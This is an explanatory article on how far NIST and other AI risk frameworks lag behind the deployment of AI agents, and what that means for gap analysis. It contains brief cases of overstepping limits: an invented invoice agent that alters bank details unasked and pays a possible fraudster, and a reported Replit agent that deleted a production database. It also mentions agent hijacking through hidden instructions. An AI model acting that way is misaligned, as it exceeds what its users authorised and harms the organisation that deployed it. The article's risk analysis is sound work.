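# The lag between AI agent deployment and published risk frameworks, and how it affects gap analysis

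## What risk frameworks, AI agents and gap analyses are

A risk framework is a published document that sets out how an organisation should identify, assess and control risks, whether or not it is legally binding. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often compare their own practice with one such framework. This comparison, called a gap analysis, produces a list of the places where their practice falls short of the framework.

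A gap analysis checks an organisation only against what the chosen framework covers. One of the most influential AI frameworks dates from January 2023, and many organisations have since started to run AI agents, which can send email, change database records or make payments. Earlier systems mostly produced text or predictions for a person to act on. If an agent carries a risk that the framework does not name, an organisation can score well on every clause and still have no safeguard against that risk. How often this happens depends on the framework's age and how broadly it is worded.

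### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, released the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023 at the direction of Congress. NIST wrote it for organisations of any size in any sector. The framework is voluntary and nobody certifies compliance with it, but Dhiman (2026) reports in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that it is increasingly an expected baseline among US agencies and in procurement.

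NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies can follow the same clause and properly end up with different safeguards. The first part of the framework covers risk in general and describes seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. The second part contains the Core, which is the main basis for a gap analysis because it lists what an organisation should have in place.

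The Core has four functions. Each function divides into categories, and each category into numbered subcategories, 72 of them in all.

| Function | What an organisation does under it | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff, keeps an inventory of its AI systems | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Describes a system's purpose, setting, components and likely effects | 5 | 18 |
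| Measure | Tests and monitors the system | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, responds to them, recovers from incidents | 4 | 13 |

Govern applies throughout the other three functions. Once its policies exist, most users would start with Map, continue to Measure or Manage, and repeat the cycle as the system and its setting change. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), eight of the thirteen subcategories on evaluating a system contain the phrase "as identified in the map function", including those on safety, security, privacy and fairness. If an organisation overlooks a risk while mapping, little in the later clauses will therefore lead it back to that risk, although a few subcategories call for procedures to track unanticipated risks and respond to previously unknown ones.

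The subcategories are worded generally. Under Map 3.5, a typical example, processes for human oversight are "defined, assessed, and documented" in accordance with the policies that the organisation set under Govern. This wording is the same for a company with a spam filter and a company with software that moves money. It does not specify which decisions a person must review, whether the review comes before or after the system acts, or how much time the reviewer has.

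NIST intended the Core to be general. It states that the Core's actions "do not constitute a checklist", and it allows organisations to select among the categories and subcategories instead of applying them all. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests actions for each subcategory, and these are voluntary too. General wording suits a technology that changes quickly, since a clause about "human oversight" does not go out of date when a new kind of system appears, but it is harder to apply. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) draws a contrast with computer security, where a separate NIST catalogue lists about 1,000 detailed controls (specific safeguards that an assessor can look for) in 20 families. The paper found no equivalent catalogue for AI in October 2023.

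NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies, sectors or uses through supplements called profiles. The most important so far is the Generative AI Profile of 26 July 2024, which covers systems that produce text, images or other content. According to Dhiman, it identifies twelve risk areas that generative AI creates or makes worse, and proposes more than two hundred actions, each linked to the framework's four functions. The risk areas include confabulation (confident false statements), data privacy, information security, intellectual property and over-reliance on AI systems. According to a passage reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, the Profile is cross-sectoral because organisations in many sectors use the same generative models. It supplements the 2023 framework and is meant to be used with it.

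Two other documents often appear alongside NIST's. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and review cycles an organisation uses to run its AI work. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Accredited bodies certify organisations against the standard, typically for three years with annual surveillance audits. The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is binding law that sorts AI systems into tiers, largely by their intended purpose, and attaches most of its duties to the high-risk tier. Dhiman reports that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone those duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

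### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools, with limited human direction at each step. A tool here is any software that the system can operate, such as a search function, a mailbox or a payment interface. An agent usually consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. When the model's text includes a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text from which the model generates its next output. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit that its developers set.

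An invented but ordinary case shows how the loop works. A company has connected an agent to its ledger, mailbox and payment system. An accounts clerk gives the agent its goal in one typed instruction: a supplier has complained that invoice 4471 is unpaid, so find out why and put it right.

The model first generates a plan to look up the invoice, find what is delaying payment, correct the fault and pay. It then outputs a tool call, a short structured request that names the ledger search and the invoice number. The program runs the search and returns the invoice's status, which is on hold because the bank account printed on the invoice differs from the one on file.

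The model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Without further input from the clerk, it makes a second call, which searches the mailbox for messages from the supplier and finds an email announcing a new bank account. A third call changes the supplier's bank details in the ledger, although the clerk's instruction didn't mention bank accounts, and a fourth releases the payment. The clerk then receives a two-line message that invoice 4471 has been paid.

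The clerk wrote one sentence and read one answer. In between came four tool calls, two of which changed something outside the conversation.

A chatbot that only returns text could have answered the same request with a list of common reasons why invoices stall, or a draft reply to the supplier. A mistake in that text would have had no effect until somebody acted on it. If the email about the new account came from a fraudster, the agent has already sent the money. With the chatbot, the clerk would have had to open the payment system and change the details by hand. The clerk might have been fooled as well, but a person would have looked at the change before it took effect.

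The boundary between chatbots and agents is blurry. A chatbot that searches the web before answering already uses a tool, although the search changes nothing. An agent that must wait for a manager's approval before each payment is still an agent, but a more restricted one. For assessing risk, what the system can change and which of its actions a person sees beforehand matter more than the label.

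Agents also fall within the scope of the 2023 framework. NIST defines an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments", and adds that such systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. The invoice agent fits that description. Being in scope does not necessarily mean that the framework's clauses name the particular risks such an agent brings.

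### How an ordinary gap analysis works

Suppose the same company wants to know whether it manages its invoice agent properly. Its analyst first chooses a reference document and records the version, the date and the clauses that the analysis will use. The choice matters because the candidate documents cover different things. In Dhiman's comparison, the EU AI Act governs the AI system and the roles of those who supply or use it, the NIST framework addresses risk management across a system's life, and ISO/IEC 42001 governs the organisation's management system. The same company can therefore get three rather different lists of shortfalls, depending on the document chosen. In this example, the analyst picks NIST's AI RMF 1.0.

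The analyst then turns the clauses into questions that evidence can answer. Map 3.5 has three verbs, and each gives a question. Has the company defined how people oversee the agent? Has it assessed whether that oversight works? Has it documented both? The framework doesn't supply these questions, so the analyst has to write them, with some help from the Playbook's suggestions. This takes a good deal of judgement, little of which is visible in the final report.

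The analyst then gathers evidence, which can include policies, system logs, training records and interviews. These sources don't all carry equal weight. Policies show what the company intended, not what happened as logs do, so an analyst who reads only policies will tend to produce a flattering result.

The analyst scores each answer on a scale fixed in advance. The Core contains no scale, so the company has to adopt one. A simple version runs from 0 to 3: 0 for nothing, 1 for an informal habit, 2 for a written process with no evidence that it works, and 3 for a written process with such evidence. The company also sets a target for each clause according to how much risk it is willing to bear. Every score below its target goes on the list of shortfalls with a fix, a named owner and a date.

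A completed row for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Clause | Question | Evidence | Score | Shortfall | Fix, owner and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 3.5 | Has the company defined, assessed and documented how people oversee the invoice agent? | A policy of March 2026 names the finance manager as overseer and requires a weekly review of payments. No record exists of any test of that review. | 2 (target 3) | Nobody has assessed whether the weekly review catches errors. | The finance manager plants ten faulty payments in a test copy of the system, and records how many the review catches, by 31 January 2027. |

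This finding is useful because it shows that the company had never tested its policy and that somebody now has to. But the row doesn't address whether a stranger's email can redirect a payment. The row for Measure 2.7, which concerns evaluating a system's security and resilience, might reveal that problem. The measure doesn't mention email or payments, though, so its row will reveal the problem only if the analyst already had something like it in mind when writing the question.

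Ee and colleagues published a small gap analysis of the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They compared the commitments with two reference structures. One was functional, based largely on the NIST framework, and sorted safety and security work into broad kinds of activity. The other followed the stages of an AI system's development. They found shortfalls in governance practices that support a culture of risk management, in pre-deployment reviews that depend on the results of a risk assessment, and in monitoring and incident response after deployment. They called the exercise illustrative, and it covered only what the companies had promised to do. Establishing how the companies behaved would have required logs and interviews.

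The same authors recommend that developers begin with the functional approach, because it is the most detailed one available and because broad protections such as good governance help against both known and unknown threats. But they list as a limitation that it can be difficult to "evaluate coverage of threats" under this approach. They therefore propose combining it with the development-stage approach and a third approach, which catalogues attackers' techniques. They expect no single framework to capture everything.

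### "Super intelligence" in US federal documents

Readers looking for newer reference documents will find that the vocabulary has changed. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in federal agencies' language. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the change applies to official correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents of the executive branch.

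The technology under discussion is the same, because the order defines SI using the existing definition of artificial intelligence in US law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. It could still change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the statutory one.

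The draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which NIST (2026) released on 9 December, is the successor to AI RMF 1.0. A reader could easily think it is about a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, which is what "superintelligence" typically means in the technology industry, Giella notes. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, could be misread in the same way. It announces a report on a workshop that took place in May, more than four months before anyone in government had to use the new name.

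Both the old and new terms will be in use for some time. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) has a new heading but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old title. The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, according to Stanciuc, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". A supplier's contract from 2025 and a federal guideline from November 2026 may therefore describe the same agent in different words. Analysts need to search for reference documents under both terms. When they compare an old clause with its newer version, they should not treat the switch from "AI" to "SI" as a change in what the clause covers.

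## How long the lag is and how to measure it

Framework lag is the time between a deployment and a publication, and the choice of which ones to count can change the result by almost two years. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. That month, NIST published a technical blog post on agent hijacking, where instructions hidden in a web page or an email take over an agent. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites that post as earlier work. The draft successor to the AI Risk Management Framework came out in December 2026. Counting from Operator's release, the lag is zero months to the blog post and 23 months to the draft.

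Both figures are correct, but neither is much use unless the reader knows which two events it measures between. The claim that frameworks run "a year or more" behind agents has the same problem, because it holds for only some pairs of events.

### Which events to compare

The first commercial release of a kind of agent is the easiest deployment date to find, because companies announce their products. It can still be hard to say which release came first. Cognition showed its coding agent Devin in March 2024 but didn't open it to all paying customers until that December. Early releases also reach few people. OpenAI at first offered Operator only to US subscribers on its most expensive plan.

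General availability, when any customer can buy the product, is a better guide to when ordinary organisations could start running agents. But this date can be too late, because vendors often label a product "preview" for months while many customers already depend on it.

A stated level of adoption, such as one project in five, more closely reflects how much risk agents create. But adoption may have reached that level before it was measured, so a lag counted from the measurement date is a minimum.

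The last candidate for the starting date is the first recorded incident, which shows that harm has actually occurred. The date depends heavily on who keeps the record and what people choose to report. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database, and the customer described it publicly. That incident can serve as a starting date, but other customers may have had similar losses earlier and not reported them.

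Publication can also be dated at several points. A request for information, in which an agency asks the public questions, shows that the agency is working on the subject but gives an organisation nothing to follow. An organisation can use a first draft as a reference, but its text may change. Final guidance is stable enough to cite in a policy or a contract.

Even final guidance may be too general for an auditor to test. The NIST clause on human oversight, for example, leaves the analyst to write the questions. NIST plans more specific material for agents through control overlays, each of which selects and adjusts controls from its existing security catalogue. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes them as "fully-specified sets of cybersecurity controls" with supplemental guidance. Publication of such an overlay is the last of the events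 that could mark the end of the lag, and the one that matters most to an auditor.

Once the events have dates, the arithmetic is simple:

lag in months = 12 × (publication year − deployment year) + (publication month − deployment month)

From May 2025 to November 2026, for example, the lag is 12 × 1 + (11 − 5) = 18 months. The formula ignores days, so it can be wrong by up to a month. If the publication event has not happened yet, the analyst can only report the lag as "at least" the number of months up to the date of the last check.

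The date on a document or in its announcement is safer to use than the one at the foot of a web page. NIST's page for a May 2026 report gives a creation date of 18 May but an "updated" date of 28 April. Its page on control overlays has an October 2026 update that records a change of name, but the concept paper itself is from August 2025.

### When agents came into use

The main coding and browser agents arrived within about a year. Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code as a limited preview in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. OpenAI previewed its coding agent Codex in May 2025 and made it generally available in October. In July 2025, OpenAI also added Operator's browsing ability to ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent, which gave far more subscribers access to a browser agent.

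The protocols that connect agents to other software are slightly older. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It is a common format for describing tools to a model, so a developer can connect a mailbox or a database once and use it with many agents. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent, a protocol that agents use to exchange messages.

Release dates show when agents became available but don't measure how many people used them. The best measurements of use are for coding agents, because these leave traces in the projects they work on, such as a recognisably named configuration file or a credit in a commit (the record of a change). Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched for such traces in 128,018 projects on GitHub, where many developers keep their code. On 21 February 2026 they estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% of the projects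 had used a coding agent, with rapid growth since March 2025. An earlier estimate, in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), was 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025.

A follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), examined 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025. It estimated that 71.8% to 76.2% of them had used a coding agent by early April 2026, compared with 26.5% to 32.9% of the older projects on the same date.

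The two ends of each range differ in how they treat hidden use. Of the 12,794 newer projects, 7,680 had agent files and another 1,510 had only commits credited to an agent, for a total of 9,190, or 71.8%. But developers can switch the credits off, and only 73.2% of the projects with agent files had any credited commits. If projects without agent files hide their use at the same rate, about 1,510 ÷ 0.732, or 2,062, of them used agents. That raises the total to 9,742, or roughly 76%. The upper figure depends on that assumption, which the researchers had no direct way to check.

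These percentages are a poor measure of how heavily each project relies on agents, because a project counts if it has even one credited commit. The same researchers found that, among projects with agent files, agents assisted in more than a fifth of commits in 42% of the newer projects and 20% of the older ones. The sample is also unusual. It covers only projects that had at least ten "stars" (bookmarks from other users), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and a large share of the newer ones are tools for building AI agents. The jump from about 30% to more than 70% therefore partly reflects a change in what people were building.

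Nobody has a comparable measurement for agents that answer customers or pay invoices. Official US statistics cover AI of every kind, including agents, so they give an upper limit. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of businesses using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on a supplement to the same survey, found 18% between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. If firms answered accurately, no more than about a fifth of US businesses can have been running agents in spring 2026.

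Between 20% and 23% of businesses in the Census survey also said they expected to be using AI within the following six months. These answers describe plans, so they don't belong in a series of figures for actual use.

Consultancies and vendors ask about agents directly in their surveys but report much higher numbers. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The services company Genpact found agents in production at 79% of its respondents' organisations, but only 20% of respondents reported broad and consistent use (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, 2026). In a survey by IBM and Oxford Economics, 48% of 1,667 senior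 executives said that agents act across workflows (EconoTimes, *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 2026).

The executives in the IBM survey were all responsible for AI at their companies, so firms without an AI programme were unlikely to be included. Genpact and IBM also sell AI services. Their figures may be accurate for the people they surveyed, but they cannot be generalised to all businesses.

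| Type of figure | What it counts | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | GitHub projects with traces of coding agents | Mid-October 2025 | 15–19% | *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* |
| Measured | The same, in 128,018 projects | 21 February 2026 | 22–29% | Robbes and colleagues |
| Measured | The same, in projects created after August 2025 | Early April 2026 | 72–76% | Robbes and colleagues |
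| Official survey | US businesses using AI of any kind | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Forecast | US businesses expecting to use AI of any kind within six months | December 2025 to May 2026 | 20–23% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Consultancy survey | Respondents at large organisations that are scaling agents | Published August 2026 | 40% (27% a year earlier) | Tinkoff and colleagues |
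| Vendor survey | Senior AI executives who say agents act across workflows | April to June 2026 | 48% | EconoTimes |
| Vendor survey | Respondents reporting agents in production | Published November 2026 | 79% | EconoTimes |

Of these, only the GitHub series has several dated measurements of actual use, so it is the one to use for a lag calculation that starts from a level of adoption. It should be labeled "coding agents", because applying it to customer-service or finance agents is guesswork.

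### When guidance on agents appeared

NIST took its first formal step towards controls for agents on 14 August 2025, when it released a concept paper proposing a series of control overlays, with separate use cases for single-agent and multi-agent systems (NIST, 2025). On 16 December, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, which adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI.

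The request for information on agent security followed on 8 January 2026, with replies due by 9 March. NIST limited it to agents whose actions make lasting changes outside the agent itself, which would include the payment and the altered bank details in the invoice example. NIST also asked whether agents were already widely deployed on the open internet and how to track the volume of their traffic, so it was evidently still looking for basic adoption figures a year after Operator's release.

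On 17 February, while that comment period was still open, NIST launched a programme of standards work, described in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The announcement promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead" but contained no guidance. In May, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reported wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats and that existing cybersecurity practices need adapting to deal with them.

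Guidance that an organisation could apply arrived in October 2026, when NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. On 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents. NIST's most recent step, the draft successor to the 2023 framework, came on 9 December.

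Most of this material is unfinished. NIST's attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), is an initial public draft open for comment until 18 December. The successor framework is also a draft, so AI RMF 1.0 remains the latest final version. As of March 2026, the Cyber AI Profile had only a preliminary draft, with the final version planned next. An analyst should check whether the final version has appeared before citing the draft.

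The overlays are further behind. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, had only one outline as of its 20 October 2026 update, and it covers predictive AI. NIST had not posted a draft for either of the agent use cases, fourteen months after the concept paper proposed them. The October incident practices are labeled "version 1.0" and are not a draft, so they are the closest thing to finished NIST guidance on agents. NIST's November report on its incident-management workshop lists updating the agency's general incident-response guidelines as future work.

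Other publishers moved faster than NIST. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer community known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, 11 months after Operator. NIST's preliminary Cyber AI Profile came out the same month. In January 2026, 12 months after Operator, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, while NIST was asking the public for information.

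This comparison is a little unfair to NIST, because a catalogue of controls that an auditor can test takes more work than a list of ten risks, and neither OWASP nor Singapore set out to produce such a catalogue. Still, in early 2026 an organisation could get a published document about agents from OWASP or Singapore but not from NIST.

The pattern extends beyond these three. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) compared the publication dates of a range of frameworks with the rise of agents, which it estimates took roughly eighteen months. Every framework it compared that has binding obligations was final before or while agents emerged. The documents that cover agents directly all date from 2025 or later, and most come from private or volunteer bodies, including OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance. The paper presents its own risk taxonomy, so its authors have some interest in finding others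 incomplete, but anyone can check the dates. In September 2026, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly found no widely accepted standards for agents' audit logs or safety tests.

The timeline below puts the two sides together.

| Date | Agents in use | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic publishes MCP | |
| January 2025 | OpenAI releases Operator | NIST blog post on agent hijacking |
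| February 2025 | Claude Code, limited preview | |
| April 2025 | Google announces Agent2Agent | |
| May 2025 | Claude Code, general availability; Codex, preview | |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent; Replit database incident | |
| August 2025 | | NIST concept paper on control overlays (14 August) |
| October 2025 | Coding agents in 15–19% of GitHub projects; Codex, general availability | |
| December 2025 | | OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications; NIST Cyber AI Profile, preliminary draft (16 December) |
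| January 2026 | | NIST request for information (8 January); Singapore's framework for agentic AI |
| February 2026 | Coding agents in 22–29% of GitHub projects | NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative (17 February) |
| October 2026 | | Incident practices, version 1.0 |
| November 2026 | | NIST attack taxonomy, draft (9 November) |
| December 2026 | | NIST successor framework, draft (9 December) |

### The lag in months

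With these dates, the formula gives the following lags for NIST. The last column names the purpose that each pair suits.

| Deployment event | Publication event | Lag in months | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth of coding agents begins, March 2025 | Overlay concept paper, August 2025 | 5 | Judging how soon the agency started to plan controls |
| Operator released, January 2025 | Request for information, January 2026 | 12 | Judging how soon the agency formally sought evidence |
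| Replit incident, July 2025 | Incident practices, October 2026 | 15 | Planning incident response |
| Claude Code generally available, May 2025 | Draft attack taxonomy, November 2026 | 18 | Judging how long security teams worked without an official list of attacks centred on agents |
| Coding agents reach a fifth of GitHub projects, October 2025 to February 2026 | Draft successor framework, December 2026 | 10 to 14 | Policy debates about whether general frameworks keep up with wide use |
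| Claude Code generally available, May 2025 | Agent controls that an auditor can test | At least 17, as of October 2026 | Planning an audit |

The fifth pair gives a range because nobody measured when adoption passed 20%. The estimate was at most 19% in mid-October 2025 and at least 22% on 21 February 2026, so this probably happened between those dates. The researchers may also have refined their search method between the two estimates, which could shift the timing.

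"A year or more" fairly describes NIST's lag when measured from the general availability of Claude Code in May 2025, or any earlier date, to the release of guidance that an organisation could use. The shortest such lag is 17 months, from May 2025 to the incident practices of October 2026. The phrase is wrong for the time NIST took to begin work, because the concept paper came three months after May 2025 and the request for information eight months after.

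A critic of NIST will tend to measure the lag from an early release to a final document, and a defender from wide adoption to an early announcement. Both figures can be accurate. The easiest way to compare them is to hold one event fixed and see how much the lag changes when the other event changes. Measured to the request for information, the lag is 22 months from the first showing of Devin and eight months from the general availability of Claude Code. Because the choice of event matters this much, a figure that doesn't name its start and end events is hard to trust.

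For a gap analysis, the most useful starting event is usually the day the organisation's own agent went live. Suppose the company with the invoice agent switched it on in March 2026, the month of its oversight policy. AI RMF 1.0 was then 38 months old. The agent ran for seven months before the incident practices appeared and eight before the draft attack taxonomy, and by 20 October NIST still had no draft overlay for it. These figures belong at the front of the company's gap analysis, next to the version and date of the reference document, because they show how long the agent ran without any guidance written for agents.

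## Why frameworks arrive after deployment

Part of the lag comes from how public bodies write frameworks, and would exist for any technology. The rest is specific to agents. People disagree about what counts as one, and there are few good records of how agents fail. Better procedures can speed up drafting but can do little about missing evidence.

### The drafting of AI RMF 1.0

Congress set the timetable for AI RMF 1.0. A provision of 1 January 2021, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, gave NIST two years to work with other public and private organisations on a voluntary AI risk management framework. It also required NIST to update the framework periodically. NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023, 25 days after the deadline.

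NIST issued a request for information on 29 July 2021, nearly seven months into that period. It later extended the deadline for replies to 15 September. The other dates below come from NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) and from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks policy changes.

| Document | Published | Comments closed | Days open | Days from closing to next document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 29 July 2021 | 15 September 2021 | 48 | 89 |
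| Concept paper | 13 December 2021 | 25 January 2022 | 43 | 51 |
| First draft | 17 March 2022 | 29 April 2022 | 43 | 111 |
| Second draft | 18 August 2022 | 29 September 2022 | 42 | 119 |
| Total | | | 176 | 370 |

The four rounds took 546 days, or about 18 months. Public comment was open for only a third of that time. The other 370 days fell between the close of one round and the release of the next document, when NIST had comments to read and a draft to revise. Without the public comment periods, the framework would have come out less than six months earlier.

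NIST planned for the project to take 18 months. When it announced the concept paper, NIST (2021) gave early 2023 as the goal for the final version, and it met that goal.

A long drafting process limits what a framework can take into account. Comments on the second draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework closed two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An appendix to the final text lists generative AI among the subjects that earlier guidance could not handle, but NIST did not publish its own guidance on it, the Generative AI Profile, until 18 months after the final text. Elham Tabassi, who coordinated NIST's AI work, had already acknowledged how quickly people were developing and using AI when the first draft came out.

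### Unsettled definitions and thin evidence

Anyone who writes a control has to specify which systems it applies to. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven laws and frameworks and finds that they define agentic AI differently or not at all. The EU AI Act and AI RMF 1.0 have no separate definition. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, reserves the term for a system that coordinates several smaller agents. The agent that paid invoice 4471 worked alone, so it isn't agentic AI under that definition, though it is under the one Osmond and Jego assembled from six developers' documentation.

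The two authors see such disagreements as the root of the problem, which seems too strong. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA needed only a short paragraph to define agents as systems that can interact with an environment, receive information and autonomously carry out actions towards a specified goal, before moving on to their ten practices. Disputed definitions can put a system outside a document's scope, but they don't have to delay publication.

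Frameworks arrive after deployment partly because evidence is missing. Justifying a specific control requires some idea of how often a failure happens and whether the control would prevent it. NIST notes in AI RMF 1.0 that experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use.

People do not agree on what to count as an incident involving an agent. The October practices define a "control incident" as a significant action that breaches the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The payment to a fraudster's account would probably not count, since the fraudster's email prompted it. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal incident rules do not fit an agent that causes harm while acting within its authority, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026),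 a review of the replies for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington.

As of November 2026, NIST still listed collecting evidence and sharing incident information as future work. Much of this evidence can only come from agents in real use, so some lag would remain even if drafting took no time.

### Neutral wording and consensus

The 2021 statute bars NIST from requiring specific technology products. NIST went further and aimed for a framework that would be "universally applicable to any AI technology" and would describe outcomes instead of prescribing methods. Such wording is durable, but detail about any one kind of system has to wait for a separate document.

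Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) show how this sorting can work. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, they drafted extra guidance on catastrophic risks for NIST to use in version 1.0, and each piece had to pass a list of tests. For example, it had to be quick to draft and review, compatible with existing standards, and "future-proof enough" for appropriate use over the next ten years. They recommended leaving anything that failed a test for later versions or supplements.

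Guidance for general-purpose AI models, the kind today's agents run on, was left for later. The tests were the researchers' guess at what NIST and its main contributors would accept, so they don't prove how NIST itself chose. But hardly any concrete advice about agents written in 2022 could have passed a ten-year test.

NIST also depends on agreement among others, because the statute requires it to incorporate voluntary consensus standards, which others have to write first. For example, Wallsten and Lam report that several companies that replied to NIST are promoting their own approaches as the foundation for agent identity, meaning how an agent proves to other software which agent it is and what it may do. NIST can wait for these approaches to converge or pick one early.

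### Politics and staff

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI promoted the NIST framework, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The framework stayed in place because it is voluntary guidance and did not depend on the order. The rescission is therefore weak evidence that politics delayed risk frameworks.

The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 had a more direct effect. In it, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework, according to a NIST notice that a revised version is in progress. None of these topics has much to do with agents. The draft successor appeared 17 months after the plan, compared with 14 months between the 2021 statute and the first draft of version 1.0.

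Version 1.0 took another ten months to become final. At the same pace, the successor would be final in about October 2027, but this is a rough projection because NIST could hold more or fewer rounds of comment this time.

Political direction can also start useful work. The same Action Plan prompted NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, which drew more than 400 participants.

The evidence on staffing is weaker. Barrett and colleagues, who were outside NIST, wrote that it "has limited resources for developing guidance". They assumed it could not write in-depth material on catastrophic risks for version 1.0, and gave this as their reason for drafting some themselves. The statute authorised $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, but Congress decides the actual budget separately. NIST worked on the overlays, the Cyber AI Profile, the attack taxonomy,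 the incident practices and the successor framework within about 16 months. A small staff would be slow with that many projects, but none of this evidence shows how many people worked on each.

### How companies release agents

Claude Code went from limited preview to general availability in three months. Codex took five months, about as long as NIST took between its first and second drafts.

A vendor can move at this speed because it needs no agreement from competitors, customers or the public. Its engineers can give a new version to a few customers, read the logs, fix what went wrong and release it to everyone. If the new version causes problems, they can restore the old one. Agents often run largely on the vendor's servers, so a customer may get a new model without installing anything. The invoice agent that the company assessed in March could be running on a different model by June, while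 its reference document stays the same.

A mistake in a framework is harder to fix than one in software because organisations copy clauses into policies and contracts, and legislators copy them into law. NIST can correct its own text but not the copies. Some of its caution is therefore reasonable, even though a software company would find it unacceptably slow.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

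The trade-off between acting early and acting on good evidence is older than AI, and David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can reverse cheaply if they prove mistaken.

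Legal scholars call a related difficulty the "pacing problem", a term in the subtitle of a 2011 collection edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Technology changes faster than the law, partly because legislatures and agencies act slowly and partly because existing rules are based on assumptions about older technology.

The two ideas imply different remedies. If slow institutions were the whole problem, NIST could solve it by writing faster. But Collingridge's dilemma implies that NIST would know less if it wrote sooner. When Operator came out in January 2025, NIST could have issued controls before many customers had built anything around browser agents, but it would have had few incidents to learn from.

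Agents are a fairly mild case of the dilemma in one respect, because a company can change settings such as an agent's payment limit in minutes. Replacing the protocol that connects the agent to a dozen other systems takes much longer, so early guidance matters more for protocols than for settings.

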